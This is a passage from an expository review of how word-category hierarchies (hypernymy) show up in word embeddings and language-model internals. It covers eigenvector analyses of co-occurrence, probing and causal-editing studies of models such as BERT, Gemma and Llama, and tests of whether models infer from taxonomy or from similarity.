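| 2 | bird, fish | 0.17 | 1.18 times |
| 3 | bird, plant | 0.05 | 1.05 times |
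| 4 | bird, tree | 0.01 | 1.01 times |

The fall also appears among pairs whose lowest shared category is equally deep in the tree, so it does not come only from specific categories covering topics that people write about more. But each point on the curve is an average over thousands of pairs, and an average can fall smoothly even when individual pairs vary widely.

### Seven words and seven patterns

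The small tree from the start, with organism at the top, is enough to work out the whole prediction. Filling in f(d) for every pair gives a seven-by-seven table, whose seven eigenvectors are easy to find using symmetry.

One pattern gives bird +1, fish −1 and every other word 0. Multiplying it by the table gives each word its entry for bird minus its entry for fish. For organism, animal, plant, tree and flower, the result is 0, because each is as many links from bird as from fish. For bird the result is f(0) − f(2) = 1.80, and for fish it is −1.80. The result is 1.80 times the original pattern, so the pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.80. The pattern that gives tree +1, flower −1 and every other word 0 is another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue.

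Animals against plants takes slightly more work. Give animal the value p, bird and fish the value q, the plant words the same values with a minus sign, and organism 0. Multiplying by the table gives new values p′ and q′:

$$p'=\big(f(0)-f(2)\big)p+2\big(f(1)-f(3)\big)q=1.80\,p+1.05\,q$$

$$q'=\big(f(1)-f(3)\big)p+\big(f(0)+f(2)-2f(4)\big)q=0.52\,p+2.11\,q$$

Organism stays at 0 because its two branches cancel. If p is 1 and q is 0.87, both values grow 2.71 times. A second solution, with q at −0.58, has the eigenvalue 1.20. The remaining three eigenvectors give the same value to all the words on a level, and a similar calculation with three unknowns finds them. In the full list, the largest eigenvalue comes first:

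| Eigenvalue | organism | animal | bird, fish | plant | tree, flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.47 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| 2.71 | 0 | 1 | 0.87 | −1 | −0.87 |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 1 and −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 and −1 |
| 1.73 | 1 | 0.07 | −0.48 | 0.07 | −0.48 |
| 1.20 | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −1 | 0.58 |
| 1.06 | 1 | −1.04 | 0.44 | −1.04 | 0.44 |

The first pattern has the same sign throughout, so it does not separate the branches. The second divides animals from plants, and the next two divide each branch again. Vectors with only two numbers per word would separate animals from plants but not birds from fish. The factorisation produces these divisions from how often pairs of words occur together, without being given a list of categories.

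Real counts add noise. Nava and Wyart cite a standard result that noise can tilt a group of patterns by at most the size of the noise divided by the gap between the group's eigenvalues and the nearest other eigenvalue. The eigenvalue for animals against plants is 0.76 and 0.91 away from its neighbours. The finer splits have an eigenvalue of 1.80, only 0.07 above that of the fifth pattern, so modest noise can blend them with it. The tree should therefore describe broad divisions well and fine ones poorly. Smolensky wanted connectionists to derive when a symbolic description holds and where it starts to fail, and this calculation does so for a very simple system.

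### Why broad divisions come first

Nava and Wyart prove that perfect binary trees of any depth, in which every word above the bottom level has exactly two immediate hyponyms, behave like the small one. They show in their first theorem that the eigenvectors can always take one of two forms. In a scaling pattern, all the words on a level have the same value. In a split pattern, the two branches below one word have opposite values, and every other word has the value zero.

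The proof generalises the cancellation between bird and fish. Swapping the two branches below any word leaves all distances unchanged, so it leaves the table unchanged. Every word outside those branches is equally far from matching words on both sides, so their opposite values cancel when a split pattern is multiplied by the table. Inside the branches, matching words still have opposite values. The result is therefore another split pattern at the same word, and the eigenvectors can be found separately among the split patterns at each word.

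The second theorem concerns the order of the eigenvalues. If f is always positive, the largest eigenvalue belongs to a scaling pattern with one sign throughout. If f also falls with distance, the leading split at each word gives everything in one branch one sign and everything in the other branch the opposite sign. The leading split at a word higher in the tree also has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of the leading split at a word lower down.

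In the small tree, animal minus plant, with all other words at 0, scores 1.80 by the measure xᵀMx for patterns of length 1. Bird minus fish scores the same, because each pair is two links apart. But the broad contrast can also include bird and fish on one side and tree and flower on the other, which raises its score to 2.71. The narrower contrast can't be extended this way, because bird and fish have no words below them. The largest eigenvalue is the highest score any pattern can reach, so having more words available can never lower it.

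This last result requires co-occurrence to depend only on distance, but not to fall with it. It resembles Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli's finding that a network learns broad distinctions first, but here the table holds counts of word pairs instead of properties. Nava and Wyart extend the result to trees with any fixed number of branches per word. In an irregular tree, such as WordNet, exchanging two branches changes the distances, so the theorems hold only approximately. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) use a related symmetry argument to explain why the vectors for the months form a circle.

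### Tests on sampled trees

To test the theory, Nava and Wyart drew perfect binary trees with 15 words each from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each of 21 different top words. They compared the eigenvectors that the curve predicts for each tree with those of the actual vectors. Comparing them one by one would be unfair, because patterns with equal eigenvalues can mix freely. If the third and fourth patterns in the real data were the sum and the difference of "bird against fish" and "tree against flower", each would have a squared cosine of only ½ with its predicted counterpart, although the pair would hold exactly the same information. They therefore compared the first k eigenvectors as a group:

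$$g(k)=\frac1k\,\lVert U_k^{T}V_k\rVert_F^2$$

The columns of U_k and V_k are the first k eigenvectors of the two tables. The formula adds the squared cosines between every column of one and every column of the other, then divides by k. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and k/15 on average for unrelated groups. To summarize the agreement in one number, Nava and Wyart added up the excess over k/15 for all values of k, which would total 7 if the agreement were perfect.

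They ran the test on two sets of vectors. One came from the leading 2,048 eigenvectors of the Wikipedia table, which word2vec approximates, and the other was Gemma-2B's unembeddings. In both, agreement was well above the level for vectors shuffled among all the words. It was also above a stricter baseline that shuffled the same 15 vectors within the tree. With smaller trees of seven words, they could test 144 top words, and most of these also beat the stricter baseline. Replacing the exponential curve with a power law made little difference.

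The result for Gemma is more impressive. The Wikipedia vectors come from the same table as the fitted curve, so that test shows mainly that an average over the whole vocabulary also describes small trees. Gemma learned from other text by predicting the next word, and nobody fitted its vectors to the curve. Its agreement also held without whitening, whereas Park and colleagues' right angles did not. But doing better than a shuffle shows only that the arrangement is not random. Nava and Wyart did not test whether a tree fits better than another orderly arrangement, such as a few overlapping topics.

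### Right angles without a purpose

Nava and Wyart also tested whether their theory produces right angles between steps and parent concepts. They built artificial vectors from the fitted curve and, as Park and colleagues had, estimated concept vectors from separate 70% samples. The cosines were again near zero, though more spread out than in Gemma. With random parents, they were again far from zero.

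The small tree shows how this happens. If the animal vector is the average of animal, bird and fish, and the bird vector is bird alone, the cosine between animal and the step to bird is −0.04. With plant as a false parent, it would be −0.56. One level up, organism is the average of all seven words, and its cosine with the step to animal is −0.02. These small values come partly from the arithmetic of averages and partly from symmetry, since two branches with the same shape have exactly the same inner product with the average of the whole tree. Neither branch can therefore be more typical of organisms than the other, which is the equal sharing that Gemma's vectors showed.

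From this, Nava and Wyart conclude that the arrangement "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". The second claim is less secure than the first. They have shown that right angles can arise without a mechanism specific to hierarchies, and so are no longer evidence for one, but not that function plays no part in Gemma. Training rewards accurate predictions, and vectors that reflect how words co-occur may help the model predict because they allow the kind of control that Park and colleagues describe. The two accounts partly answer different questions, one about what the arrangement makes possible and the other about where it comes from.

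Nava and Wyart call the artificial vectors "purely co-occurrence-driven", which is also generous, because they took the entire tree from WordNet and only two numbers, 1.967 and 1.235, from the counts. The experiment shows that right angles follow if co-occurrence falls smoothly with distance in a taxonomy. Repeating it with vectors from the real, irregular Wikipedia counts would be a harder and more direct test of the claim.

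### A tree without a top

Like PMI, the table of counts is symmetric, which limits what the theory can explain about hypernymy. Under the fitted curve, all word vectors have the same length and the cosine between words one link apart is always 0.29, so bird is as close to its hypernym, animal, as to its hyponym, owl. At two links, the cosine also doesn't distinguish siblings from a word and its hypernym, since it is 0.08 both for bird and fish and for bird and organism.

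Since f always falls with distance, anyone who knew all the entries could work out every distance and draw every link in the tree. They could not tell which word belongs at the top, because making "animal" the root instead of "organism" changes which words are hypernyms but does not change any distance.

The first pattern in the list of eigenvectors measures how central a word is. Organism is central because the tree is balanced, and more general words have higher values, with 1 for organism, 0.97 for animal and 0.59 for bird. The fifth pattern sets organism against the words on the lowest level. But in the chain owl, bird, animal, the first pattern gives the middle word the highest value and gives owl and animal equal ones, so it does not show which of those two is more general. A learner could still guess that words at the ends of branches are specific and words in the middle more general,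 and in a large taxonomy this might work fairly well. The guess would rely on an assumption about the usual shape of taxonomies that the counts do not supply.

The normalisation also removes word frequency, which is at least a crude clue to which of two linked words is the hypernym. Nava and Wyart explain only how the branches are arranged, though they describe their subject more broadly as how hypernymy appears in the geometry of vectors. The direction of the relation must come from something else in the text, such as explicit statements.

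### Beyond selected words and simple models

The theorems show that a tree in the statistics produces a tree in the vectors, but they don't explain why the statistics have this shape. Writers may mention birds and animals together because they are thinking in categories, or because birds and animals appear in the same places and stories. The choice of words also contributes to the tree shape. Nava and Wyart kept only nouns that are single tokens in Gemma, and a filter for ambiguity cut these from 17,566 to 11,735. The filter assigns each word one place in the tree, but it cannot remove the word's other meanings from the counts. For example, "plant" passed the filter, but its counts still include the times Wikipedia uses it to mean a factory.

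A less selective study, *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026), looked for dense clusters in the published vectors of word2vec and of GloVe, a similar system. The seven clusters in word2vec included news-agency boilerplate, surnames and basketball players, which evidently occur together in lists and datelines. None held animals, colours or body parts. This does not refute Nava and Wyart, since the words in a category can share a direction without forming a dense cluster, and the clusters support their premise that co-occurrence shapes the geometry. But the clusters also show that text has strong patterns of co-occurrence that have little to do with any taxonomy, and that choosing words from WordNet hides most of these patterns.

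Language models add a further difficulty because their vectors change from layer to layer and depend on context. In the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model, Nava and Wyart found agreement above the baselines but much weaker than in the unembeddings. They fed in each word without a surrounding sentence, which may partly explain the weaker agreement. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports that the right angles persist at every layer, with an average cosine of 0.72 between a concept and its parent. If the step from parent to concept is orthogonal to the parent's vector, that cosine makes the step almost as long as the parent's vector. The part of the bird vector that distinguishes birds from animals in general would then be almost as long as the part they share. If each concept's vector is an average over its examples,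 the arithmetic of averages would explain part of this result too.

As Nava and Wyart acknowledge, no theory yet derives the tree from the training of a transformer, but later work has come closer. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) groups their theory with others that explain a static geometry, typically in simplified models, and studies how real models transform their vectors between layers. It found that the average effect of attention over a corpus correlates strongly with word co-occurrence. This would let co-occurrence counts influence a transformer's internal vectors, although the average omits what attention does in a particular sentence.

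The geometry may also depend on when in training it is measured. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) trained models to predict the next word in artificial languages where hidden categories determined the answer. The models organised their vectors by category, but this arrangement could later give way to one based on individual words. The paper suggests that narrow models keep the categories because they have little room for finer distinctions. Large language models have more room, so results from small models may not carry over to them.

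*Latent Taxonomies* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that a transformer can form a whole tree inside its layers. In its experiments, two small models were trained further on text that conveyed a new taxonomy, and the vectors from a middle or later layer of each were then clustered. The clusters matched the true tree perfectly in OLMo 2 1B and almost perfectly in the smaller Pythia 160M. Neither model's vectors yielded the tree before the extra training, so it was not simply an artifact of the clustering. This match is much stronger than the weak agreement Nava and Wyart found in middle layers, but it does not confirm their explanation. Text that teaches a taxonomy also changes which words occur together, so the models could have built the tree from either the taxonomy the text conveyed or the co-occurrences.

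## Can hypernymy be read from the inside of a language model?

Clustering can show that the vectors for birds are close together, but not whether "animal" is more general than "bird". Researchers usually look for that relation by training a probe on pairs of word vectors.

A high score can mean several things. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on pairs whose hypernym is always "bird" or "fish", then tests it on pairs that include new words:

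| What the probe has learned | sparrow, bird | sparrow, fish | sofa, furniture |
|---|---|---|---|
| which words are often hypernyms | accepts | wrongly accepts | may accept |
| what birds are like and what fish are like | accepts | rejects | has to guess |
| the relation "is a kind of" | accepts | rejects | accepts |

The first probe has only memorised typical hypernyms, as classifiers for older word vectors often did. The second has found real information about two categories, but that information doesn't carry over to a third. Only the last has found the hypernymy relation, and the language model may still not use it.

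### Probes of BERT

Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020), in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, trained a probe on BERT's vectors for words in Wikipedia sentences. They drew word pairs from nine categories, such as bird, vehicle and building. Half the pairs were true, such as "skyscraper, building", and the false half used a neighbouring category, such as "skyscraper, vehicle", so chance accuracy was 50%.

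| Vectors the probe received | New hyponym, familiar hypernym | Both words new |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, both words | 92.8% | 58.5% |
| BERT, hypernym only | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| best older word vectors, both words | 62.5% | 58.2% |

The high score came from pairs with a familiar hypernym and a new hyponym. (Cao and colleagues' summary of the study reverses this.) Memorised hypernyms can't explain the score, because a probe that received only the hypernym did no better than chance. The results look like the second row of the sparrow table. BERT's vectors contain a good deal of information about which things are buildings, and the probe did not find a general relation it could apply to a new category. But nine categories are very few to learn such a relation from, so the probe's failure is weak evidence that BERT's vectors don't contain one.

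Ravichander and colleagues also tested BERT without a probe, by having it complete sentences such as "A robin is a ...". Choosing among the nine categories, BERT was right for 67.5% of 576 words in the singular but only 44.1% in the plural ("Robins are ..."), and it got both forms right for 36.6%. Its errors included "cars are trees". A person who knows that a car is a vehicle also knows that cars are vehicles. BERT did better, at 78%, on pairs that occur on Wikipedia in the form "X is a Y", so the researchers suspected that it was largely recalling sentences.

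Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, looked for the shape of the whole tree. They fitted a matrix B that stretches and rotates BERT's vectors until lengths match positions in WordNet:

$$\text{distance}(x,y)\approx\lVert B(h_x-h_y)\rVert^2,\qquad \text{depth}(x)\approx\lVert Bh_x\rVert^2$$

Here h_x is BERT's vector for x, and distance and depth each have their own B. Distance counts the links between two words, and depth counts the links from a word up to the top. Together they would suffice to recover hypernymy in a tree, because y lies above x exactly when the distance between them equals the depth of x minus the depth of y. In the small tree, bird has depth 2 and animal has depth 1, and they are one link apart, so animal lies above bird. Plant also has depth 1 but is three links from bird, so it does not lie above bird. Depth therefore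 supplies the direction that symmetric co-occurrence counts lack.

The probe used only 19 of the 1,024 dimensions to predict depth, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the true depths. For distance, it used 263 dimensions and the correlation was about 0.80. When the researchers substituted randomly generated trees, the correlations were only 0.13 and 0.22, so the probe could not fit just any tree.

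The depth score may overstate how well BERT represents depth. The test covered nouns and verbs together, and WordNet's verb hierarchy is much shallower than its noun hierarchy, so a probe could get part of the ranking right just by telling verbs from nouns. The test also used held-out sentences rather than held-out words, so the probe could have learned the depths of common words in training.

Lin and Ng (2022) studied transitivity in *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?* They took chains of three meanings from WordNet, such as humanoid, automaton and artifact. Their probe gives each new pair the label of the most similar pair in its training data. It correctly labelled the outer pair ("a humanoid is an artifact") 66.2% of the time, and 82.4% of the time when it had correctly labelled both links in between.

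Lin and Ng stress the remaining 18%, since a system that obeyed the rule would never accept both links and reject the conclusion. The 82% is also weaker evidence of transitivity than it looks, because their probe compares the first word with other first words and the second with other second words. If "humanoid" has passed as a hyponym and "artifact" as a hypernym, the pair "humanoid, artifact" is likely to pass too, without transitivity. The training data also contained outer pairs from other chains, and the false pairs never included a true pair in reverse order.

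### Two words in one prompt

A language model can relate two words if they occur in the same text. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, put each pair of words into a neutral sentence such as "Consider A and B together". They averaged the model's vectors over the sentence and trained a probe to classify the pair as hypernym, hyponym, synonym, antonym or unrelated. No word appeared in both training and test pairs. Random guessing would be right about 20% of the time.

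In the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the probe recognised 75% of the pairs in which the second word was the hypernym and 84% of those in which it was the hyponym. For Pythia-70M, which is about a hundredth of the size, the figures were 54% and 58%. The signal was spread over many layers, mostly around the middle of the network.

This probe scored far above chance on words that were not in its training data, which Ravichander and colleagues' probe did not do. The difference may be partly because each sentence let the model process the words together. The probe may still have used a shortcut, such as detecting that the first word is specific and the second general.

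Diera and Scherp also removed or inserted the features that mattered most to the probe. Hypernymy was easy to strengthen but hard to suppress, while hyponymy was easy to change in either direction. But they measured these effects on the probe's decisions, not on the model's word predictions, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses these features.

### Maps from a child to its parent

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hierarchy can be read from a language model and whether changing it alters the model's predictions. They studied the middle layers and included names of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", whereas Park and colleagues' work on right angles had covered only the unembeddings of single tokens.

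They began from the computation that leads a model from a child, such as "dolphin", to its parent, "Cetacea" (the group that contains whales and dolphins). This computation passes through several nonlinear layers, but they approximated it by a linear map:

$$o\approx W_r\,s+b_r$$

Here s is the child's vector in an earlier layer and o is the parent's vector in a later one. To find W_r, they measured how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly, and averaged the results over eight examples. The label r stands for one level of one hierarchy, so the step from depth 3 to depth 2 among organisms has its own map. They then ran the map backwards from each parent's vector to get a direction v_c, which represents "child of c" in the earlier layer:

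$$v_c\propto W_r^{\dagger}(o_c-b_r)$$

The symbol † marks an approximate inverse. The method assigned each child to the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the child's vector.

The test used parts of each hierarchy that were not used to fit the map. For locations, the maps were fitted on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested on Asia and Africa. This is a demanding test of generalisation, because the map has to work for parents it was not fitted to.

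To test for a causal effect, they edited the child's vector h in every layer, subtracting the direction of its true parent c and adding that of another parent c′:

$$h\leftarrow h+\beta\,\lVert h\rVert\,(v_{c'}-v_c)$$

where β sets the strength of the edit. They counted an edit as successful if the model then gave c′ a higher probability than c. For Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were:

| Domain | Example of a link | Correct parent | Successful edits | Successful edits with simple averages |
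|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Cairo, Egypt | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Research topics | Information Systems, Computer Science | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Persons | Lionel Messi, soccer player | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Organisations | Toyota, automotive company | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Organisms | dolphin, Cetacea | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.18 |

The last column uses the average vector of a parent's known children instead of v_c. These averages identified the right parent in 29% to 47% of cases, but editing with them had little effect outside the location domain. The directions from the maps are evidently closer to what the model uses.

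Only some of these links are hypernymy. Cairo is part of Egypt, not a kind of Egypt, and Messi is an individual rather than a kind of soccer player. The organisms best match a WordNet-style taxonomy, and their scores are in the middle of the range.

Sakata and colleagues first removed every item that the model had answered wrongly in a multiple-choice test. For Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the narrowest research topics from 4,464 to 1,959, but removed only about a tenth of the most specific locations. The scores therefore measure how a model encodes links it already knows, not how much of a taxonomy it knows. The main experiments used the same prompt as the filter. If a model reliably picks the right parent in response to a prompt, something in its layers must determine that choice. Sakata and colleagues discovered that a linear map recovers much of this information, even for new parts of the hierarchy.

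How often the edits succeed depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. In the multiple-choice format, edits to Qwen3 14B's vectors for organisms succeeded only 12% of the time, and the researchers suggest that what drives this model's predictions may not be linear. But with plain prompts of the form "a dolphin is a", even edits using the simple averages worked 54% of the time for the same model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate for organisms rose from 57% to 80%. Qwen3 14B's low score may reflect the multiple-choice format more than how the model represents animals.

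A successful edit makes the model more likely to name a different parent for "dolphin", but it could do this by promoting that parent word directly, without changing how the model categorizes dolphins. If the categorization had changed, the model's other answers should change too, for example about whether a dolphin has gills.

### One hierarchy or several?

The maps worked best when their inverses had a rank of about 150 to 250, in models whose vectors have 3,072 to 5,120 numbers. Sakata and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy occupies a fairly small subspace. The method itself is likely to impose some limit of this kind, because inverting a map magnifies the noise in its weakest components. But these ranks are in line with the 263 dimensions that Limisiewicz and Mareček needed for distances in BERT.

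The researchers also applied maps fitted in one domain to another. The maps often still identified the right parent, but edits based on them mostly failed, and for some pairs of domains they almost never worked. This shows that a map can read information from a model without capturing what the model uses. The result also bears on the dispute about rules. If a model applied a single "is a" operation to all content, a map fitted to people should work for animals too. The edits suggest that the model uses a separate operation for each domain, although these maps may have failed to capture a shared one.

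Sakata and colleagues nevertheless argue that the domains have a similar internal structure. When plotted, the directions v_c from the same branch cluster together and tend to spread out by depth within it. To compare whole domains, they used persistent homology, a method of tracking when balls growing around each point join into clusters or form loops. The resulting distances between two hierarchical domains were mostly 0.3 to 2.5, compared with about 4.3 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary texts such as film reviews.

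This comparison is the weakest part of the study. The points for the hierarchical domains had been mapped, averaged and rescaled to length 1, while the nouns from film reviews were raw vectors from the model. The shared processing alone could make the hierarchical domains look alike. A fairer baseline would put categories with no hierarchy through the same steps.

### Words from unrelated sentences

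Cao and colleagues set a harder test, in which the two words come from different sentences and neither sentence is a question about categories. Their nouns come from SemCor, a collection of articles in which people marked the WordNet meaning of each word, so "plant" in the sense of a car factory isn't counted as an organism. The probe labels each pair of words as hypernymy, hyponymy, whole, part, synonymy, antonymy or "unrelated". It computes a bilinear score for each relation, using a separate matrix for each. The matrix for hypernymy turns the vector for "gym" into a direction, and the hypernyms of "gym" should lie further along it than other words do.

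The probes learned from 2.7 million combinations of two words and a relation, in which the words were either directly linked or unrelated. Another 6.9 million indirect combinations were used only to test transitivity. The data are less varied than their size suggests, because the direct hypernymy examples come from 3,571 pairs of meanings that recur in many sentences. No word in a direct test pair had appeared in training.

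Since a probe can score well by learning which answers are common, Cao and colleagues trained a second set of probes on random vectors and subtracted their scores. For hypernymy, the differences were:

| Model | How it learns | Direct links | Right in both orders | Indirect links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | predicts the next word | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| ModernBERT | fills in hidden words | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
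| LLaDA 8B | fills in hidden words over many steps (diffusion) | 0.19 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| fastText | one fixed vector per word | 0.12 | 0.06 | −0.06 |

The columns for direct and indirect links give the F1 score, which is 1 only if the probe identifies every true case and no false ones. The column between them tests asymmetry by giving the share of pairs that the probe labels "hypernymy" in one order and "hyponymy" in the other.

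Before the subtraction, Llama scored 0.49 on direct links, 0.25 on asymmetry and 0.55 on indirect links. The score on indirect links is the highest, but random vectors reached 0.40 there because every indirect pair is a case of either hypernymy or hyponymy. Llama's advantage over random vectors stayed above 0.10 for pairs two to six links apart and disappeared by nine links. Cao and colleagues suggest that words many links apart, such as "gym" and "object", occur in such different contexts that little connects them.

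Llama has about twenty times as many parameters as ModernBERT, and its training text differs from LLaDA's, so its lead does not show that predicting the next word is the best way to learn hypernymy.

The weak result for transitivity does not count against a stored hierarchy either. Quillian's memory model stores a hierarchy without a direct link from "canary" to "animal". A language model could likewise follow direct links one after another when a question requires it, without arranging "gym" and "object" in any special way beforehand.

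Cao and colleagues also asked whether this information comes from the word itself or from its context. To remove the word, they replaced it with a mask or, for Llama, used the preceding word's vector. To remove the context, they disabled attention to the surrounding words. Llama's score for direct hypernymy fell by 0.17 without the word and by 0.06 without the context. The other two language models lost slightly more without the context than without the word (0.15 against 0.11 for ModernBERT, and 0.17 against 0.12 for LLaDA). The comparison is not quite even, because ModernBERT and LLaDA can still use the context on both sides of a masked word, while Llama has only the preceding context. For indirect links, removing the context raised Llama's score by 0.07. The model seems to identify distant hypernyms from its general associations with the word, and the particular sentence seems to interfere.

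### Does this count against learning meaning from text?

Cao and colleagues describe their results as "possible counter-evidence" to the view that distribution alone is enough to learn the meanings of words. Their main reason is that synonymy was among the hardest relations to find, with scores only 0.08 to 0.12 above random vectors, while hypernymy did about twice as well in the language models. If words in similar contexts have similar meanings, as Harris held, synonymy should have been the easiest. The researchers had excluded trivial pairs such as "bird" and "birds".

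This is a puzzle for a simple reading of Harris, but weak evidence about what text can teach. A model may have learned a relation that a linear probe fails to find, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge when they decline to draw conclusions about performance on tasks. Their main results also come from the final layer, which in Llama has to prepare the prediction of the next word. Every model in the study learned from text alone, so attributing the low scores to text would require a comparable model that also learned from another source, such as images, and scored higher on the same test.

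The results do count against the more specific idea that hypernymy is a fixed spatial relation between any two word vectors, wherever the words occur. That idea looks wrong, or at best roughly true for direct links. Sakata and colleagues got their much higher scores by prompting the model for a parent and using layers where it is computing the answer. Together, the two studies suggest that a language model computes much of the hierarchy when a prompt requires it, instead of encoding it in a readable form in every vector. However, the studies differ in too many other ways to establish this. A direct test would apply the same probe to the same words with and without a question about their category.

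### When the structure appears

Children learn to categorise speech sounds, then to identify words, then to combine them into new meanings. In *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026) start from this sequence to study how networks develop. To study how categories of words develop, researchers can train probes on versions of a model saved during training.

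He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, did this with the unembeddings of Pythia, a family of models saved at many points during training. They trained a separate probe for each of 35 broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals, and tested it on words it had not been trained on. The categories became readable between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through Pythia's training. Like the second probe in the sparrow table, these probes recognise members of a category, so the results show when broad groups appear, not when the "is a" relation does.

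Such knowledge may appear in a model's vectors before it appears in its answers. After "The keys to the cabinet", an early version of Pythia-1B scored "is" higher than "are". When He and colleagues scored the same internal vector with the unembeddings from the end of training, "are" came out higher. The model had already encoded that the subject was plural, but its early unembeddings did not yet turn that information into the right verb. In small models trained from scratch, making the unembeddings learn faster closed the gap sooner and hardly changed the final quality of the predictions. The researchers tested grammar and simple reasoning, not hypernymy, but their results are a reason to distrust any estimate of when a model learned a taxonomy if the estimate is based only on the model's answers.

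In one transformer, broad categories appeared before finer ones, which fits the mathematics of smaller networks. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) followed the transformer through 150,000 steps of training on an artificial language with three levels of categories. By step 24,000 its word vectors had separated into the two broadest categories, with no visible groups inside them, and the finer divisions came later. As with Elman's network, the designers had built the categories into the language.

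A model can also lose such structure. *Latent Taxonomies* reports that its model stopped generalising according to a new taxonomy when further training no longer included the text that supported it.

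## Do language models infer from the hierarchy or from similarity?

In 1998 the psychologist Steven Sloman found that people extended a new property of birds more readily to robins than to penguins, even though they agreed that both are birds, as Rodriguez and colleagues recount. In a stored taxonomy, the property would apply equally to both. Sloman concluded that people may judge how similar two categories are instead of consulting a stored taxonomy. The two methods usually give the same answer because most birds resemble one another. Language models may also rely on similarity, but researchers can change a model's internal vectors and see whether its answers change.

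### How people extend properties

Jönsson and Hampton (2006), in *The inverse conjunction fallacy*, describe another of Sloman's results. Given that all animals use norepinephrine as a neurotransmitter, people find it more convincing that all mammals use it than that all reptiles do, although both conclusions follow with certainty. People are also more easily convinced that all robins have ulnars when told that all birds have them than when told that all animals do, although robins belong to both groups.

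Similarity could also explain why people sometimes accept two category statements but reject the conclusion that follows from them. In a 1982 study by James Hampton, people agreed that a car headlight is a kind of lamp and that a lamp is a kind of furniture, but denied that a headlight is a kind of furniture. Headlights resemble lamps and lamps resemble furniture, but headlights have little in common with furniture.

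Jönsson and Hampton found the same pattern in beliefs about familiar things. They gave 21 students 28 test sentences each. Half were about a whole category ("All sofas have backrests") and half were about an unusual subset of one ("All uncomfortable handmade sofas have backrests"). The students accepted 72% of the general sentences but only 51% of the specific ones, although the specific sentence has to be true if the general one is. Jönsson and Hampton suggest that people average how much a feature matters to each of the combined concepts. Backrests matter a great deal to sofas but hardly at all to uncomfortable handmade things, so they matter somewhat less to uncomfortable handmade sofas than to sofas in general. An unusual description may also make people think of exceptions, which is sensible if they take "all" to mean "nearly all".

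### Membership against resemblance

Rodriguez and colleagues frame their study in Smolensky's terms, asking whether something like a taxonomy could arise from the statistics of word use. They took 2,016 true pairs, such as bird and robin, from a collection of everyday objects, and added as many false ones. Half of the false pairs for each category used the non-members most similar to it, such as bees for birds, and half used the least similar. Each of the resulting 4,032 pairs went into a question with an invented property: given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable? The researchers compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

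$$P_{\text{rel}}(\text{Yes})=\frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes})+p(\text{No})}$$

An answer counted as correct if this value was above 0.5 for a true pair or below 0.5 for a false one. They did all this twice, once with similarities based on word use and once with similarities based on people's choices of the odd one out.

The four models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2, all trained to follow instructions. They were right for 84% to 90% of pairs with the word-use similarities and 79% to 85% with the human ones, where guessing would give 50%. Replacing "are daxable" with "have feps" in half of the questions hardly changed the scores. When the two properties in a question differed, the models correctly preferred "No" in 83% to 98% of cases, so their answers did not depend only on the pair of nouns.

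Similarity alone cannot easily explain these answers. For each category, Rodriguez and colleagues divided the pairs at the median similarity, so every similar non-member was closer to the category than every dissimilar member. A model that relied on similarity would therefore favor "Yes" more strongly for bees than for penguins. On average, the models did the opposite, usually favoring "Yes" for dissimilar members and seldom for similar non-members. The exception was Llama 3 with the human similarities.

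Similarity still made a difference. Among members, and separately among non-members, the average probability of "Yes" was higher for the more similar ones. The models' answers also correlated with similarity, at 0.26 to 0.42 when measured by word use and 0.59 to 0.68 when measured by human judgements. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because a model that always answered correctly would produce one too. A quarter of the pairs are false pairs with very low similarity. If members and the remaining non-members were evenly mixed across the other three quarters, that model's correlation would be about 0.4. Comparing members only with members, and non-members only with non-members, avoids this problem.

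### Finding the judgement inside a model

A mixture of rule and resemblance in the answers could come from separate mechanisms whose outputs the model combines, or from one mechanism that never distinguished them. To investigate this, Rodriguez and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method that looks for the part of a model's activity that plays a particular role in a hypothesised calculation. They assumed that the model works out whether B is a kind of A, checks that the properties match, and answers "Yes" if both hold. The search then goes as follows:

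1. Take two questions, a base about birds and orchids, where the answer should be "No", and a source about birds and robins, where it should be "Yes".
2. Run the model on both and record its vector at the same layer and the same word position.
3. Rotate both vectors, which describes the same points with new axes.
4. Replace some of the base's rotated numbers with the source's, leaving the rest alone.
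5. Rotate the result back, let the model finish the base question, and check whether its answer has changed to "Yes".
6. Adjust the rotation and the choice of numbers until such swaps have the predicted effect as often as possible, then test them on new pairs.

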